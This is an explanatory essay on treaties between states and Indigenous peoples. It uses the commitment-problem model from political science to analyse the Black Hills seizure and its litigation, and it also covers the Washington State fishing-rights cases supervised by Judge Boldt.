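# Treaties between unequal peoples and the institutions that revise them

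## Why agreements between unequal peoples are hard to keep

A treaty between a state and an Indigenous people is a formal agreement in which two political communities take on lasting obligations to each other. In most such treaties in North America, the Indigenous people gave up territory, and the state promised to make payments, keep settlers off the land they kept, or respect hunting and fishing rights. The United States ratified about 368 treaties with Indigenous peoples between 1778 and 1868, according to *1871* in American Indian magazine. In Canada, New Zealand and Australia, the state is called the Crown in these agreements.

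The balance of power between the two sides seldom lasted. The Encyclopedia of the Great Plains says that both colonizing powers negotiated the early treaties because neither could defeat the Indian nations in war. After 1812 the balance of population shifted towards the settlers, and treaties became a way to acquire land from people who could rarely refuse to sell. The encyclopedia's examples of consent obtained by fraud and duress include the Lakota surrender of the Black Hills in 1877. The timing of the exchange also made agreements harder to keep, because a people that cedes land gives it up at once, while the state fulfils its promises over generations and holds the land throughout.

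### How such a treaty differs from a contract and from a treaty between states

The parties to a contract are subject to the same law and courts. If one breaks the contract, the other can sue for its losses within a time limit. Two states that sign a treaty have no common legislature above them, and neither has to accept the other's courts as the final interpreter of the text. A treaty with an Indigenous people begins like an agreement between nations but comes to be governed by the domestic law of one of them.

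Canadian judges call these treaties *sui generis*, Latin for "of their own kind", as the Supreme Court of Canada (2024) did in a ruling on two treaties of 1850. The law firm Fasken's *Restoule decision finds the Crown breached its promise* (2024) quotes the Court's reason, that the treaties come out of a special relationship between the Crown and Indigenous peoples. Mondaq's *A Return to the Council Fire* traces the idea to a one-sided act, the Crown's assertion of sovereignty over Aboriginal societies.

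The label has practical effects. A private creditor who waits too long loses the right to sue, but the Court held that Ontario's limitations statute did not bar claims under the 1850 treaties. Barriston Law, another firm, attributes this to the constitutional nature of treaty obligations. Judges also hold the Crown to a standard they call the honour of the Crown, which requires it to carry out its treaty promises diligently. Law360's *Quebec failed 'honour of the Crown' obligations* reports how Justice Kasirer of the same court distinguished this standard from ordinary contract law in a dispute over Indigenous policing agreements. Every contract carries a duty of good faith, but the honour of the Crown applies only when a contract between the state and an Indigenous group serves reconciliation between them.

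The US Constitution makes treaties part of the supreme law, and Origins' *Treaties and Sovereign Performances, from Westphalia to Standing Rock* notes that this includes treaties with Indian nations. A treaty with the Cherokee therefore formally has the same legal status as one with France. But in *Cherokee Nation v. Georgia* (1831), Chief Justice John Marshall classed the Cherokee as a "domestic dependent nation", which could not sue Georgia in the Supreme Court as a foreign state might. If France dislikes an American reading of a treaty, it can retaliate, look for allies or withdraw, whereas the Cherokee had to rely on American courts and politicians.

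### The stronger party as lawmaker and judge

Once the land has changed hands, the Indigenous people usually lives inside the borders of the state it signed with, where its members are a small minority of voters or, for long stretches of history, had no vote. The state's legislature decides whether to ratify the treaty, whether to fund it, and whether to pass a later statute that contradicts it. Ending or overriding an agreement without the other party's consent is called unilateral abrogation.

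In California's 18 treaties of 1851, more than 100 Indigenous nations agreed to give up some 66 million acres and keep about 8.5 million. California's senators opposed reservations on land that held minerals, the Senate refused to ratify the treaties, and the nations lost the land without compensation. In 1871, Congress ended treaty-making with Indian nations through one line in a spending bill. It agreed to honour the treaties already ratified, as American Indian magazine records, but did not need any Indian nation's consent to the change.

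Judges hold office under the state's constitution, apply its legislature's statutes, and can order only what its law allows. They sometimes rule against their own governments. In the 2024 case, the Canadian judges called the handling of the 1850 treaties a "mockery" of the Crown's promise, and by then neither Canada nor Ontario disputed the breach. But even a court's independence comes from the state, and a people whose case the judges reject has few other places to take it.

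### Final terms, adjustable terms and standing bodies

A **fixed settlement** is an agreement that the parties intend to be permanent, with no scheduled review of its terms. An **adjustment clause** sets when and how an agreement's payments or duties change, for example by raising an annual payment with inflation. A **standing institution** is a permanent body, such as a tribunal, court or commission, that hears complaints about an agreement or reviews its terms. One example is New Zealand's Waitangi Tribunal, which inquires into Māori claims that the Crown has breached the Treaty of Waitangi.

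A single agreement can combine fixed terms, adjustment clauses and a standing institution. It may settle land permanently, set payments by a formula, and let a court resolve disputes about the formula. The choice of terms matters most when circumstances change. If a treaty fixes a payment for ever, the recipients bear the risk that it will become trivial. An adjustment clause moves some of that risk to the payer, but the clause may go unused if the payer is responsible for applying it. A standing institution lets someone other than the payer consider the complaint. How much this helps depends on whether the institution can issue binding orders or only make recommendations.

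**Entrenchment** is legal protection that makes a rule harder to change than an ordinary statute. A legislature can usually repeal an ordinary statute by a simple majority, but changing an entrenched rule may require two thirds of its members, a referendum, or the agreement of other governments. Treaty rights in Canada have constitutional protection, which is a strong form of entrenchment. If a tribunal rests on an ordinary statute, a new majority can abolish it about as easily as it can override the treaty, so the tribunal also depends on the stronger party keeping its word. Entrenchment protects a rule against repeal but does little to stop a government from ignoring it.

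### The commitment problem

A state can break a treaty even if it signed in good faith, and the other side can see this coming. The political scientists James Fearon and Robert Powell worked out the logic while studying war. A **commitment problem** exists when a bargain fails because one side will later have both the power and the incentive to break its promise. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon argues that this can happen even when both sides know the odds of a fight and understand each other's motives perfectly, because no third party can guarantee the bargain.

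Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gives four conditions. The parties are dividing a stream of benefits and cannot commit themselves to future divisions of it. Each can use some form of power to lock in a share. Using that power destroys part of the benefits. The balance of power also shifts over time. Powell's possible reasons why the parties cannot commit include anarchy between states, the absence of the rule of law, and the inability of one Congress to bind another. The last of these can apply to a treaty inside a working democracy.

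Suppose two sides, A and B, share 100 units today and another 100 tomorrow. If they fight, each side loses 20 units and the winner gets everything from then on. A would win a fight today with probability 0.8, but by tomorrow that probability falls to 0.2. Tomorrow, B will also be able to propose how to divide the units, and A will have to accept or fight.

If A fights today, it expects 0.8 × 200 − 20 = 140, and B expects 0.2 × 200 − 20 = 20. Together they expect 160 out of a possible 200, so some peaceful deals would leave both better off. For example, B could let A have all 100 today and promise it 60 of the 100 tomorrow. A would end with 160 and B with 40, each 20 more than they expect from war.

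But tomorrow A would gain only 0.2 × 100 − 20 = 0 by fighting. A will then accept any division, even one that leaves it nothing, so B has no reason to hand over the 60. A can foresee this today. Peace is worth at most 100 now plus 0 later, which is less than 140, so A fights.

| Outcome | A gets | B gets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| War today | 140 | 20 | 160 |
| Peace, B pays nothing tomorrow | 100 | 100 | 200 |
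| Peace, B pays 40 tomorrow | 140 | 60 | 200 |
| Peace, B pays 60 tomorrow | 160 | 40 | 200 |

B also loses from this, ending with 20 when a promise that A could believe would have left it 40. A rising power can therefore have good reason to want to be bound by its promises. A fears the terms it would have to accept in a later peace, not an attack. Fearon makes this point about declining powers in general and uses 1914 as an example. Austrian and German leaders feared what a stronger Russia could demand in the Balkans without a war. Russia might have liked to promise restraint, but nobody could have enforced the promise, so it was hardly worth proposing.

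A court can make peace possible by penalizing B for refusing A what it is owed. A needs at least 40 tomorrow to do as well as it would in a war. If B would lose 40 or more by refusing, through fines, lost revenue or lost office, it does at least as well by giving A the 40. The court does not have to be stronger than B, but the penalty has to be large enough. With a penalty of 30, B is 10 better off refusing, and A, foreseeing this, fights today. If complaints succeed only half the time, the penalty has to be at least 80.

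The example is a little harsher than Powell's own test. It lets B dictate tomorrow's terms, as Fearon's model lets the rising state do. Powell counts as credible anything that B could hand over and still do no worse than by fighting. Fighting tomorrow would bring B 0.8 × 100 − 20 = 60, so B could in principle leave A the other 40, and A would then be exactly indifferent between peace and war. Without Powell's discounting of the future, the condition under which bargaining must break down is

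M_B(tomorrow) − M_B(today) > V − [M_A(today) + M_B(today)]

where M is what a side can secure by force and V is everything there is to share. The left side measures the shift in power, and the right side measures what the two would save by not fighting. Here both equal 40. If A's chance tomorrow were 0.1 and not 0.2, the left side would be 50, and no offer that B had any interest in honouring would be enough.

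In the early North American treaties, the Indigenous nation was in A's position and the settler state was in B's. Many nations signed and did not fight, which is consistent with the model. If A's chance of winning today is 0.6 or lower, fighting is worth at most 100 to A, and A may do better to take what it can get now. The commitment problem then leads to a broken promise rather than a war. A party in A's position should insist on payment up front, but a people that traded land for annuities gave up the land first and was to be paid over time.

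Fearon and Powell are concerned with large, rapid shifts in power, whereas settlement took decades. The dissertation *Commitment and conflict* extends the model to shifts that play out over many periods, and concludes that slow but persistent ones can also cause preventive war. In Chadefaux's *Bargaining over power* (2011), however, shifts in power never lead to war if the parties can negotiate over the sources of power themselves, as states do when they create demilitarized zones. In North America, settler numbers were a large part of that power, so the equivalent would have been a promise to hold settlers back. Congress authorized the army to remove squatters in 1807, but the army rarely did so, and in 1841 Congress gave squatters a permanent right to buy the public land they occupied ahead of other bidders. A government that depends on settlers' votes has as much trouble committing to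 restrain them as committing to pay.

Modern civil wars show something similar. Fearon (2004), in *Why Do Some Civil Wars Last So Much Longer than Others?*, examined 128 wars between 1945 and 1999 and found that conflicts over land between a minority on a country's periphery and state-backed migrants lasted unusually long. He argues that rebels turn down regional autonomy because they expect the government to take it back once it regains strength, and that political pressure for migration into the region strengthens this expectation. Fearon found the pattern by sorting these same cases, and he concedes that he should have set some aside for a test, so although his explanation fits the cases, they do not independently confirm it.

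The best evidence against expecting much from institutions comes from the American treaties. Spirling (2012), in *U.S. Treaty Making with American Indians*, digitized almost 600 agreements, including rejected treaties and later agreements left out of the count of 368, and used their wording to rank them from mild to harsh. Terms grew harsher in the 1820s, as American power grew. The reform of 1871, which took negotiation away from the president, made little visible difference. Spirling (2014), in *US Treaties with American Indians a Product of Power Differential*, concluded that institutional arrangements do little for the weaker party when the other side has overwhelming power.

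Spirling's conclusion seems right about the reform he studied but too broad as a general rule. The 1871 change altered who bargained for the United States, but it gave the tribes no body that could impose consequences for a broken promise. In the terms of the example, B had no more to lose by refusing than before. A treaty's wording is also weak evidence of whether anyone later kept it. Spirling's result is a good reason to ask what a given institution can make the stronger party do.

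How hard a particular agreement is to keep depends on who can change the terms, who decides whether a party has broken them, and what the injured party then gets. In the example without a court, B can change the terms, B alone decides whether it has broken them, and A gets nothing if it has.

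## The Black Hills: a treaty broken nine years after it was signed

The Black Hills are a range of pine-covered mountains in western South Dakota and eastern Wyoming. In 1868 the United States guaranteed them by treaty to the Sioux, a group of related peoples of the northern Plains also known as the Oceti Sakowin. Congress took the hills by statute in 1877. In 1980 the Supreme Court upheld an award of about $105 million for the taking, but the Sioux tribes have refused the money ever since because they want the land.

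### The treaty and its rule on consent

The Fort Laramie Treaty of April 1868 ended a war over settlers' incursions into Sioux territory. The Sioux gave up their right to occupy territory outside a new reservation, and they agreed to stop opposing railroads that did not cross it. Some commentators still thought that the Sioux leader Red Cloud had won outright. The Supreme Court's 1980 opinion quotes a writer of 1904 who knew of no other American war after which the government had conceded every demand and received nothing, which overstated the Sioux victory.

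The Great Sioux Reservation covered about half of what is now South Dakota, including the Black Hills. The United States pledged it to the "absolute and undisturbed use and occupation" of the Sioux and agreed that no unauthorized person would ever settle there or pass through. The Sioux could also hunt on certain lands outside it for as long as there were enough buffalo.

Article XII, as reproduced in Teaching American History's *United States v. Sioux Nation of Indians*, made any treaty ceding part of the common reservation invalid unless at least three-fourths of the adult men with an interest in the land had signed it. This protected the Sioux against a few leaders signing land away under pressure.

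The land guarantee was fixed, but the treaty created no body to hear complaints about it, and the US Army was responsible for keeping settlers out. The government's promises of help were also to last a much shorter time than its promise of land. It promised clothing for 30 years but food for only four, hoping the Sioux would become farmers. If farming failed, they would still own the land but would depend on the government's goodwill for food.

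### Gold, hunger and the Act of 1877

In the summer of 1874, Lieutenant Colonel George Custer led an Army expedition into the Black Hills and found enough gold to mine profitably. The Sioux considered the expedition a breach of the treaty, and a chief named Fast Bear called Custer's trail "that thieves' road". According to the U.S. Claims Court's *Sioux Nation of Indians v. United States* (1979), news of the gold was public by late August, and large numbers of miners and settlers then entered the area.

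At first the Army tried to keep prospectors out. In September General Philip Sheridan ordered troops to use force against companies of them, but he also said he would support settlement if Congress ended the Sioux treaty rights. The next year a government commission offered $6 million for the hills, or $400,000 a year in rent. Sioux leaders knew about the gold and would not sell for less than $70 million. A federal body later put the land's value in 1877 at $17.1 million, about three times the offer and a quarter of the asking price.

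After the talks failed, President Ulysses Grant decided in November 1875 that soldiers should stop resisting the miners, and he kept the decision secret. The government's lawyer, Louis Claiborne, defended this policy before the Supreme Court in *United States v. Sioux Nation of Indians* (1980). According to the hearing transcript, he argued that only the Army's entire resources could have stopped the invasion. He may have been right about its scale, but that does not explain why Grant hid the order from the people whose land it exposed.

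In December 1875 officials told Sioux hunters outside the reservation to return by 31 January or be treated as "hostiles". The hunters were exercising a treaty right, and the severe winter prevented them from complying. The Army then attacked. Sioux fighters defeated Custer at the Little Bighorn in June 1876, but the Army took the weapons and horses of those who later surrendered, which left them dependent on government rations.

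By August 1876 the four years of food promised in the treaty had run out, and Congress was paying for rations it had no obligation to provide. That month it passed a law ending the funding until the Sioux ceded the Black Hills and gave up their outside hunting grounds. Claiborne stressed in 1980 that Congress never cut off the rations and had only threatened to do so starting a year later. The threat was probably enough to coerce people who had no horses or guns.

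A commission under George Manypenny arrived in September with a text already written. The commission ignored Article XII and presented the text only to chiefs and leading men, so about 10% of adult Sioux men signed. On 28 February 1877 Congress enacted the terms anyway. The Act removed more than 7 million acres from the reservation, including the Black Hills, and ended Sioux hunting rights outside it. In exchange the government promised food until the Sioux could support themselves, if their children attended school and people living on farmable land worked. It also added about 900,000 acres of grazing land in the north.

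The case fits the commitment problem, with two complications. Gold greatly increased what the government could gain by breaking its promise, and much of the shift in power came from a military campaign that the government itself started.

### How the law allowed it

The commissioners' document was called an "agreement" because Congress had ended treaty-making with tribes in 1871. Before then, a treaty needed the approval of two thirds of the Senate, and members of the House resented having to fund promises on which they had no vote. Afterwards the executive still sent commissioners to negotiate, but both houses approved the resulting agreements as ordinary statutes, by simple majority. The 1871 law left existing treaties in force, so it did not by itself authorize Congress to break the 1868 treaty.

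Spirling found that this change of procedure made little visible difference to the terms, whose harshness he measured from the wording. He compared the documents by the short sequences of characters they shared, a technique called a string kernel, which keeps more information about word order than a word count does. He then used principal component analysis to find the main line along which the documents differed. He interpreted that line as harshness because language about peace and friendship was typical of one end and language about ceding land was typical of the other.

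The treaty of 1868 would look generous on such a measure, although the government abandoned it within nine years. Comparing terms from before and after 1871 is also difficult, because American power was rising throughout and the tribes that signed late were often not those that had signed early. These conditions could hide a modest effect of the new procedure. Spirling's evidence that power shaped the terms is stronger than his evidence that procedure made no difference.

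Congress could override the treaty under a different rule, that a later statute prevails over an earlier treaty. The Supreme Court had applied this rule to a Native nation in the *Cherokee Tobacco* case of 1871, when it held that a federal tax law overrode an exemption in a Cherokee treaty. The rule also applies to treaties with foreign states, but a foreign state keeps its rights under international law even after Congress changes American law.

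The leading decision, *Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock* (1903), came a generation after the Black Hills Act. Kiowa, Comanche and Apache representatives had sued to stop the sale of land that the Medicine Lodge Treaty of 1867 reserved for them. Their treaty also required three-fourths of adult men to sign any cession, but in 1900 Congress passed a law opening the reservation, based on an agreement that too few men had signed.

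In *Lone Wolf*, the Supreme Court held that Congress could pass laws that conflicted with treaties made with Native nations. It also presumed that Congress had acted in perfect good faith and said that judges could not examine its motives. Anyone harmed would have to ask Congress for relief. A judge of the Court of Claims later called the ruling "the Indians' Dred Scott decision", after the 1857 ruling that denied citizenship to Black Americans.

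The consent rule in both treaties therefore gave no protection against an ordinary statute, although it looked like entrenchment. A commissioner who followed the rule could not obtain a valid cession with the signatures of only a small minority, but Congress could take the land without any signatures. *Lone Wolf* also seemed to settle the question of payment in the government's favour, because a court that had to presume good faith could hardly examine whether the price was fair. The Sioux eventually won their claim for payment, but American courts still hold that Congress may override a treaty.

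### Sixty years of litigation

The federal government cannot be sued without its consent, so the Sioux needed permission from Congress to sue over what Congress had done. After they had lobbied for years, a 1920 statute let them bring their claims to the Court of Claims, the federal court for money claims against the government. They filed in 1923, and the court dismissed the case in 1942.

People later disagreed about whether the court had ruled on the merits of the Sioux claim in 1942. The court said that the 1920 law did not authorize it to ask whether the 1877 price was adequate, and it called the claim a moral one, which suggested that the Sioux had never had a hearing on the merits. But it also accepted that Congress had tried to give the Sioux something equivalent to their land, which suggested that they had been heard and had lost.

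In 1946 Congress created the Indian Claims Commission, which operated until 1978. Tribes had five years to file grievances that had arisen before its creation. Unlike a court, the Commission could compensate a tribe for dealings that were less than fair and honourable even where no legal right existed. But Congress allowed it to award only money. Congress itself had the power to return land, and in 1970 it passed a separate statute returning Blue Lake and the surrounding land in New Mexico to Taos Pueblo.

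The Sioux filed with the Commission in 1950 and lost in 1954. They persuaded the Court of Claims that their former lawyer had left an inadequate record, and the Commission reopened the case in 1958. In a preliminary decision in 1974, the Commission held by four votes to one that the Act of 1877 was a taking of property, which requires just compensation under the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution.

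The government did not dispute that its dealings had been dishonourable or that it owed the $17.5 million. Whether it had also taken the Black Hills unconstitutionally mattered because an award for a taking carried interest from 1877, while an award for dishonourable dealings carried none.

In 1975 the Court of Claims wrote of the government's conduct that a "more ripe and rank case of dishonorable dealings" would probably never be found in American history. It still ruled against the Sioux on interest, because the 1942 decision had settled that question, "rightly or wrongly". The doctrine of *res judicata* prevents a party from bringing a decided claim again.

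Congress twice changed the rules in favour of the Sioux. In 1974 it barred the government from deducting the cost of food from awards, a change its sponsors aimed at this case. Without that change, decades of spending on rations could have cancelled the whole $17.5 million. In 1978 Congress told the Court of Claims to decide the taking question afresh and disregard its earlier judgment against them. The court did so in 1979, on the old evidence, and ruled for the Sioux.

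### The argument over the rations

The Supreme Court affirmed the result on 30 June 1980 in *United States v. Sioux Nation of Indians*, with only Justice William Rehnquist in full dissent. The majority approved a test of whether Congress had honestly tried to pay the Sioux what the hills were worth. If so, Congress had only changed the form of tribal property, as a guardian might sell a ward's house and invest the proceeds. Otherwise, it had taken the property and owed compensation.

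Claiborne's best evidence was the cost of the food. By 1942 the government had spent about $43 million on rations under the 1877 promise, while the land was valued at $17.1 million. He argued that even after allowing for interest, the United States had repaid the principal long before. The arithmetic is plausible, since at 5% interest, payments of $1 million a year would clear a debt of $17.1 million in about 40 years.

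The majority answered that the test was what Congress had believed in 1877. Nobody in Congress had then described the rations as a fair price for the hills, and nobody expected the Sioux to need the rations for so long. The justices also concluded that the food was a substitute for the hunting life the government had ended. A Senate committee had made this point in 1974, writing that the government had committed two wrongs, depriving the Sioux of their livelihood and of their land, and should not count one payment as compensation for both.

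This seems the better view. The government had reduced the Sioux to dependence, so feeding them was at least partly the cost of its own campaign. But the majority's approach makes the outcome depend on reconstructing what legislators believed a century earlier. Rehnquist complained that historical fashion had changed since 1942 but the evidence had not, and he thought it unfair to judge the government by later morals.

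He also objected that Congress had set aside a final judgment and ordered a new trial, which the Constitution leaves to judges. The majority replied that Congress had only waived one of the government's defences, as any party to a lawsuit may do, and had left the court free to rule either way. Unlike an ordinary party, though, the government also wrote the rules on what the Sioux could claim, where they could claim it and whether an earlier defeat in court counted against them.

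Article XII now helped the Sioux recover interest, an effect that nobody could have intended in 1868. Claiborne pointed out that no court had ever found a taking where a tribe had agreed to a cession, even under duress or at a very bad price. If three-fourths of the men had signed in 1876, the Sioux might still have recovered the underpayment, but without interest. The Bureau of Indian Affairs (1978) reported such an award, of almost $44 million, for other lands that the Sioux had ceded in 1868, and Claiborne confirmed that it would carry no interest. On his account, the missing signatures were worth about $88 million to the Sioux in 1980, although Article XII had not kept them on the land in 1877.

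### Simple and compound interest

In *Sioux Nation of Indians* (1979), the U.S. Court of Claims awarded $17,553,484, of which $450,000 was for gold that trespassers had removed before the Act. Interest ran at 5% a year on the other $17,103,484 from 28 February 1877 until payment.

That comes to $855,174 a year. Over 103 years the interest is about $88.1 million, and with the principal and the gold the total is about $105.6 million.

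| Method, 5% for 103 years | Interest | Principal and interest, without the gold |
|---|---|---|
| Simple interest, as the court awarded | $88.1 million | $105.2 million |
| Interest compounded yearly | $2.59 billion | $2.60 billion |

Teaching American History describes the award as compound interest but gives the interest as $88 million, which only simple interest can produce. The Supreme Court's opinion mentions an annual rate of 5% without naming the method. The lower court's opinion, which the Supreme Court affirmed, describes the Commission's award as simple interest, and the figures Claiborne gave the justices match this.

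The method of calculating interest made an enormous difference because the case had taken so long. Over 103 years, simple interest at 5% multiplies a sum by 6.15, the same as compound growth of about 1.8% a year. The Sioux received about 4% of what compounding at 5% would have given them. Under simple interest, a debt also grows by a smaller percentage each year, so a government has little financial reason to settle an old claim quickly.

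### Why the tribes refuse the money

The Sioux name for the hills is He Sapa. In a lawsuit described in CBS News' *9 tribes sue to stop exploratory drilling in Black Hills*, nine tribes call them "the heart of everything that is". Many Sioux see payment for the hills as the price of a sale they never agreed to, and accepting it would seem to give the consent that the commissioners failed to get in 1876.

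Scherer (2004) records in *United States v. Sioux Nation of Indians* that even before the 1980 victory, the Sioux disagreed among themselves, and some disagreed with their lawyers, over whether to seek money at all. Those who wanted only the land prevailed. Forgoing the money is a hardship, since the Sioux are among the poorest people in the United States.

The Oglala Sioux Tribe sued for the land itself in 1980. The federal courts dismissed the case because Congress had made the Indian Claims Commission the only route for such claims. A tribe could therefore win a ruling that the government had wrongfully taken its land and still have no court where it could sue for the land's return.

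Refusing the money may not preserve a legal claim either. The Supreme Court considered this question in *United States v. Dann* (1985). The government had sued Mary and Carrie Dann, two Western Shoshone sisters, for trespass because they grazed cattle in Nevada without a federal permit. The sisters replied that the Western Shoshone had never lost title to the land. The Indian Claims Commission had awarded the tribe about $26 million for it. In 1979 the government put the money into a Treasury account in the tribe's name, but the tribe would not cooperate in a plan to distribute it.

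Under the Commission's founding statute, payment of an award ended all claims on the matter. A lower court had ruled that no payment had been made, since no Shoshone had received anything. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, holding that payment to a trustee counts as payment to the beneficiary. The United States was both the tribe's debtor and its trustee, so in effect it could discharge its debt by moving money between its own accounts, without the tribe's acceptance. The justices left open whether the sisters had individual rights.

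The Black Hills award also came from a claim under the Commission's statute, so the same reasoning very probably applies to it. If so, the tribes' refusal has little effect in court. It still has some political value, because no official can say that the Sioux took the money and agreed to the loss of the hills.

Nobody outside the tribes and the government knows how much the fund now holds. Scherer put it above $600 million by the late 1990s. Teaching American History puts it at more than $2 billion. Nauman (2025), in *Black Hills still not for sale, Oglala Sioux Tribe rejects FOIA request*, reports speculation that the interest alone exceeds $1 billion. Starting from $600 million in 1998, growth of about 2% a year would have brought the fund to $1 billion by 2025, and growth of about 4.5% would have brought it to $2 billion. Either rate is possible for a government-managed trust, so the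 published values are best treated as estimates.

In 2025 a CNN reporter filed a Freedom of Information Act request with the Interior Department for the real figure. The department notified the Oglala, who asked it to keep the balance confidential. Their president, Frank Star Comes Out, called the request an underhanded way of getting the tribe to accept the award implicitly. In its formal response, the tribe raised more practical concerns, that commercial partners who knew about the money might bargain harder and that individuals might press their leaders to distribute it. The second concern suggests that tribal leaders do not assume support for refusing the award will last.

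Star Comes Out also told Nauman that the Sioux tribes would be open to negotiating with the Interior Secretary on ways to resolve the claim without selling the land. Some tribes have bought pieces of the Black Hills on the market. CBS News reports that they bought parts of Pe'Sla, a meadow used for ceremonies, in 2012, 2015 and 2018.

In May 2026, nine tribes sued over a permit for graphite drilling near Pe'Sla. Advocacy groups brought a separate case and won an order halting the work for two weeks. The mining company withdrew its plan within days, according to Associated Press' *Black Hills drilling project canceled after backlash from tribes* (2026). The plaintiffs in both cases argued that the Forest Service should have carried out an environmental review. Environmental and heritage statutes, which also protect people who have no treaty, gave the tribes a quicker remedy than the 1868 treaty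 ever had, though only against one project.

The next month, all nine tribal nations in South Dakota voted to develop legislation that would return federal land in the hills (Perez, 2026, *Tribal Nations in South Dakota push forward Black Hills proposal*). The initiative dates from 2020. Supporters also hope to protect the region from mining and water pollution (Rooney, 2026, *Tribes working to get Black Hills land returned*). Congress would have to pass the bill. Senator Bill Bradley introduced bills with a similar aim in 1985 and 1987, but neither became law.

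## Fishing treaties in Washington State: old terms under continuing court supervision

In 1854 and 1855, tribes in what is now Washington State gave up most of their land in treaties that protected their right to fish. Like the Sioux treaty of 1868, these treaties had fixed terms and created no body to hear complaints. By the early 1970s the tribes were catching only about 2% of the salmon and trout. A federal court has supervised the fishing clause since 1974, and its rulings allow the tribes to take up to half of the harvest.

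### The promise and its erosion

Isaac Stevens, the first governor of Washington Territory, negotiated eleven treaties in less than a year. In the six that later reached the U.S. Supreme Court, the tribes ceded millions of acres for $207,500 and small reservations. They also kept the "right of taking fish, at all usual and accustomed grounds and stations", which they would hold "in common with" the territory's citizens.

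The fish were mainly salmon and steelhead trout, which hatch in rivers, mature in the ocean and return to the same rivers to spawn. Native people made up about three-quarters of the area's 10,000 inhabitants and supplied most of the settlers' fish. Stevens wanted to prevent settlers from monopolizing the fisheries and told one gathering of tribes, "This paper secures your fish." Nobody discussed how to divide the catch if fish became scarce, because both sides thought the supply was inexhaustible.

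Commercial canning grew rapidly in the 1890s, and non-Native fishermen came to dominate the catch. Private landowners blocked access to fishing sites, while the state charged licence fees and restricted nets. The tribes won several cases against these practices. In *United States v. Winans* (1905), the Supreme Court protected Yakama access to a site on the Columbia River, where the owner used fish wheels that could catch salmon by the ton. In 1942 the Court struck down the licence fees.

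In 1973 the Supreme Court also rejected a state ban on catching steelhead with nets. The ban let everyone fish with a hook and line, but there were 145,000 licensed sport fishermen and only a handful of tribal ones. Each of these rulings ended one practice without setting the tribes' share of the catch.

### How Judge Boldt read the treaties

In 1970 the federal government sued Washington State on behalf of seven tribes, and seven more later joined the case. The parties disagreed about how many fish the treaties guaranteed. The tribes claimed as many as they needed. The federal government proposed half the catch or the tribes' needs, whichever was less. The state's Department of Fisheries offered a third, while its Department of Game argued that the tribes had no right to any particular share.

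In *United States v. Washington*, Judge George Boldt (1974) had to interpret a treaty clause that most of the tribal negotiators could not read. The government's interpreter had translated it into Chinook Jargon, a trade language of about 300 words that some of the negotiators did not know. Boldt applied a rule from an 1899 Supreme Court case that judges should read a treaty's words as the Indians would naturally have understood them. The rule makes sense because the United States drafted the treaties in its own language and employed the interpreter. Under a similar rule in contract law, courts interpret an unclear term against the party that drafted it.

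An Interior Department legal opinion lists related rules. Judges should resolve doubts in the tribes' favour and consider the circumstances of the negotiations as well as the text. They should also treat a treaty as a grant of rights from the tribes to the United States, a principle from *Winans*. A tribe therefore keeps any right it did not give up, even if the treaty does not mention it.

Boldt held that fishing "in common with" others meant sharing the opportunity equally, so each side could take up to 50% of the harvestable fish. According to the Encyclopedia of Puget Sound, he relied on a dictionary for this reading. That was the weakest step in his reasoning, since an English dictionary is poor evidence of what the tribes understood when the treaty was explained in Chinook Jargon. They had probably expected to go on fishing as before, which supports a substantial share but not specifically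 half.

Boldt also limited the state's power to regulate tribal fishing outside the reservations. The state had to show that a restriction was necessary to preserve a run of fish and that it could not achieve the same result by restricting other fishermen. After three years of trial preparation, the state had produced almost no credible evidence that tribal fishing had endangered any species.

### Resistance and the 1979 decision

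Boldt ordered the Department of Fisheries to write rules protecting the tribes' share. Non-Native fishermen challenged the rules in state court, and in 1977 the Washington Supreme Court held that the department could not comply with his order. The Department of Game refused to comply. Boldt then took over managing the fishery himself where necessary, with help from federal law enforcement. A federal appeals court wrote that, apart from some school desegregation cases, no federal decree that century had met such concerted resistance.

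In 1979 the U.S. Supreme Court voted six to three to uphold the tribes' right to a share of the fish. The majority thought that only a chance to compete with thousands of settlers would have been a poor return for the large amount of land the tribes gave up. Justice Lewis Powell, dissenting, argued that the treaties guaranteed only access to the fishing grounds. He pointed out that they also gave the tribes an exclusive right to take fish on their reservations, which nobody interpreted as a right to all the fish that passed through.

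The record of the negotiations supports the majority, because access alone had left the tribes with 2% of the catch, though Powell's objection has some merit as a reading of the words. The majority acknowledged that its earlier decisions required some division but not an equal one. It defended 50% as a customary way to divide something that two parties hold in common.

The justices capped the tribes' share at 50%. Up to that limit, the tribes could claim only as many fish as they needed for a "moderate living". The justices also counted fish caught on reservations and fish taken for ceremonies and personal consumption toward the tribes' share, though Boldt had excluded both.

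For example, suppose 100,000 salmon return to a river and 40,000 of them must survive to spawn, which leaves 60,000 harvestable. Tribal members catch 4,000 on their reservation and another 2,000 elsewhere for ceremonies and their own meals. If nobody catches any of these salmon at sea, the two rulings divide the harvest as follows.

| | Boldt's rule, 1974 | Supreme Court's rule, 1979 |
|---|---|---|
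| Fish excluded from the division | 6,000 | 0 |
| Fish to divide equally | 54,000 | 60,000 |
| Tribes' total catch | 33,000 | 30,000 |
| Other fishermen's catch | 27,000 | 30,000 |

If 60,000 fish were available and the tribes could make a moderate living from 20,000, the court could reduce their share to that number and leave 40,000 for everyone else. The tribes would get no more than 30,000 even if they needed 45,000. The Supreme Court had in effect added an adjustment clause to the treaty, which could lower the tribes' share below half but not raise it above half.

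The tribes' catch also depends on the size of the run. If only 50,000 salmon return, 10,000 are harvestable and the tribes can take 5,000. If 40,000 return, nobody can take any.

### How the court stays in charge

Boldt issued a permanent injunction, a court order with no end date, and kept continuing jurisdiction over the case. Paragraph 25 of the injunction let any party return to his court over a new dispute. In an ordinary lawsuit, the judge's work largely ends with the judgment, and a new dispute requires a new suit.

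Under the 1974 procedure, the parties first had to try to settle a dispute themselves. If they failed, one of them could file a "Request for Determination" setting out the facts and its legal arguments. The others usually had seven days to respond. The judge could then decide the question, hold a hearing, or refer the question to a special master, an expert appointed by the court. The special master could summon witnesses and recommend a decision, but the judge made the final ruling.

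A new dispute becomes a sub-proceeding, a smaller case within the original one. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington amended paragraph 25 in August 1993 (*Vessel Licensing Consent Decree*, 1994), but the system continued. In 2016 the court was still issuing rulings under the 1970 case number, including *United States v. Washington* (2016).

Tribes have used the procedure to settle questions that the 1974 trial left open. In 1989 they asked the court to rule that "fish" included shellfish. According to the Justice Department's *U.S. v. Washington*, they won the right to half the shellfish from natural beds. They later gave up their claims to commercial beds in a settlement that provided $33 million to acquire beds of their own.

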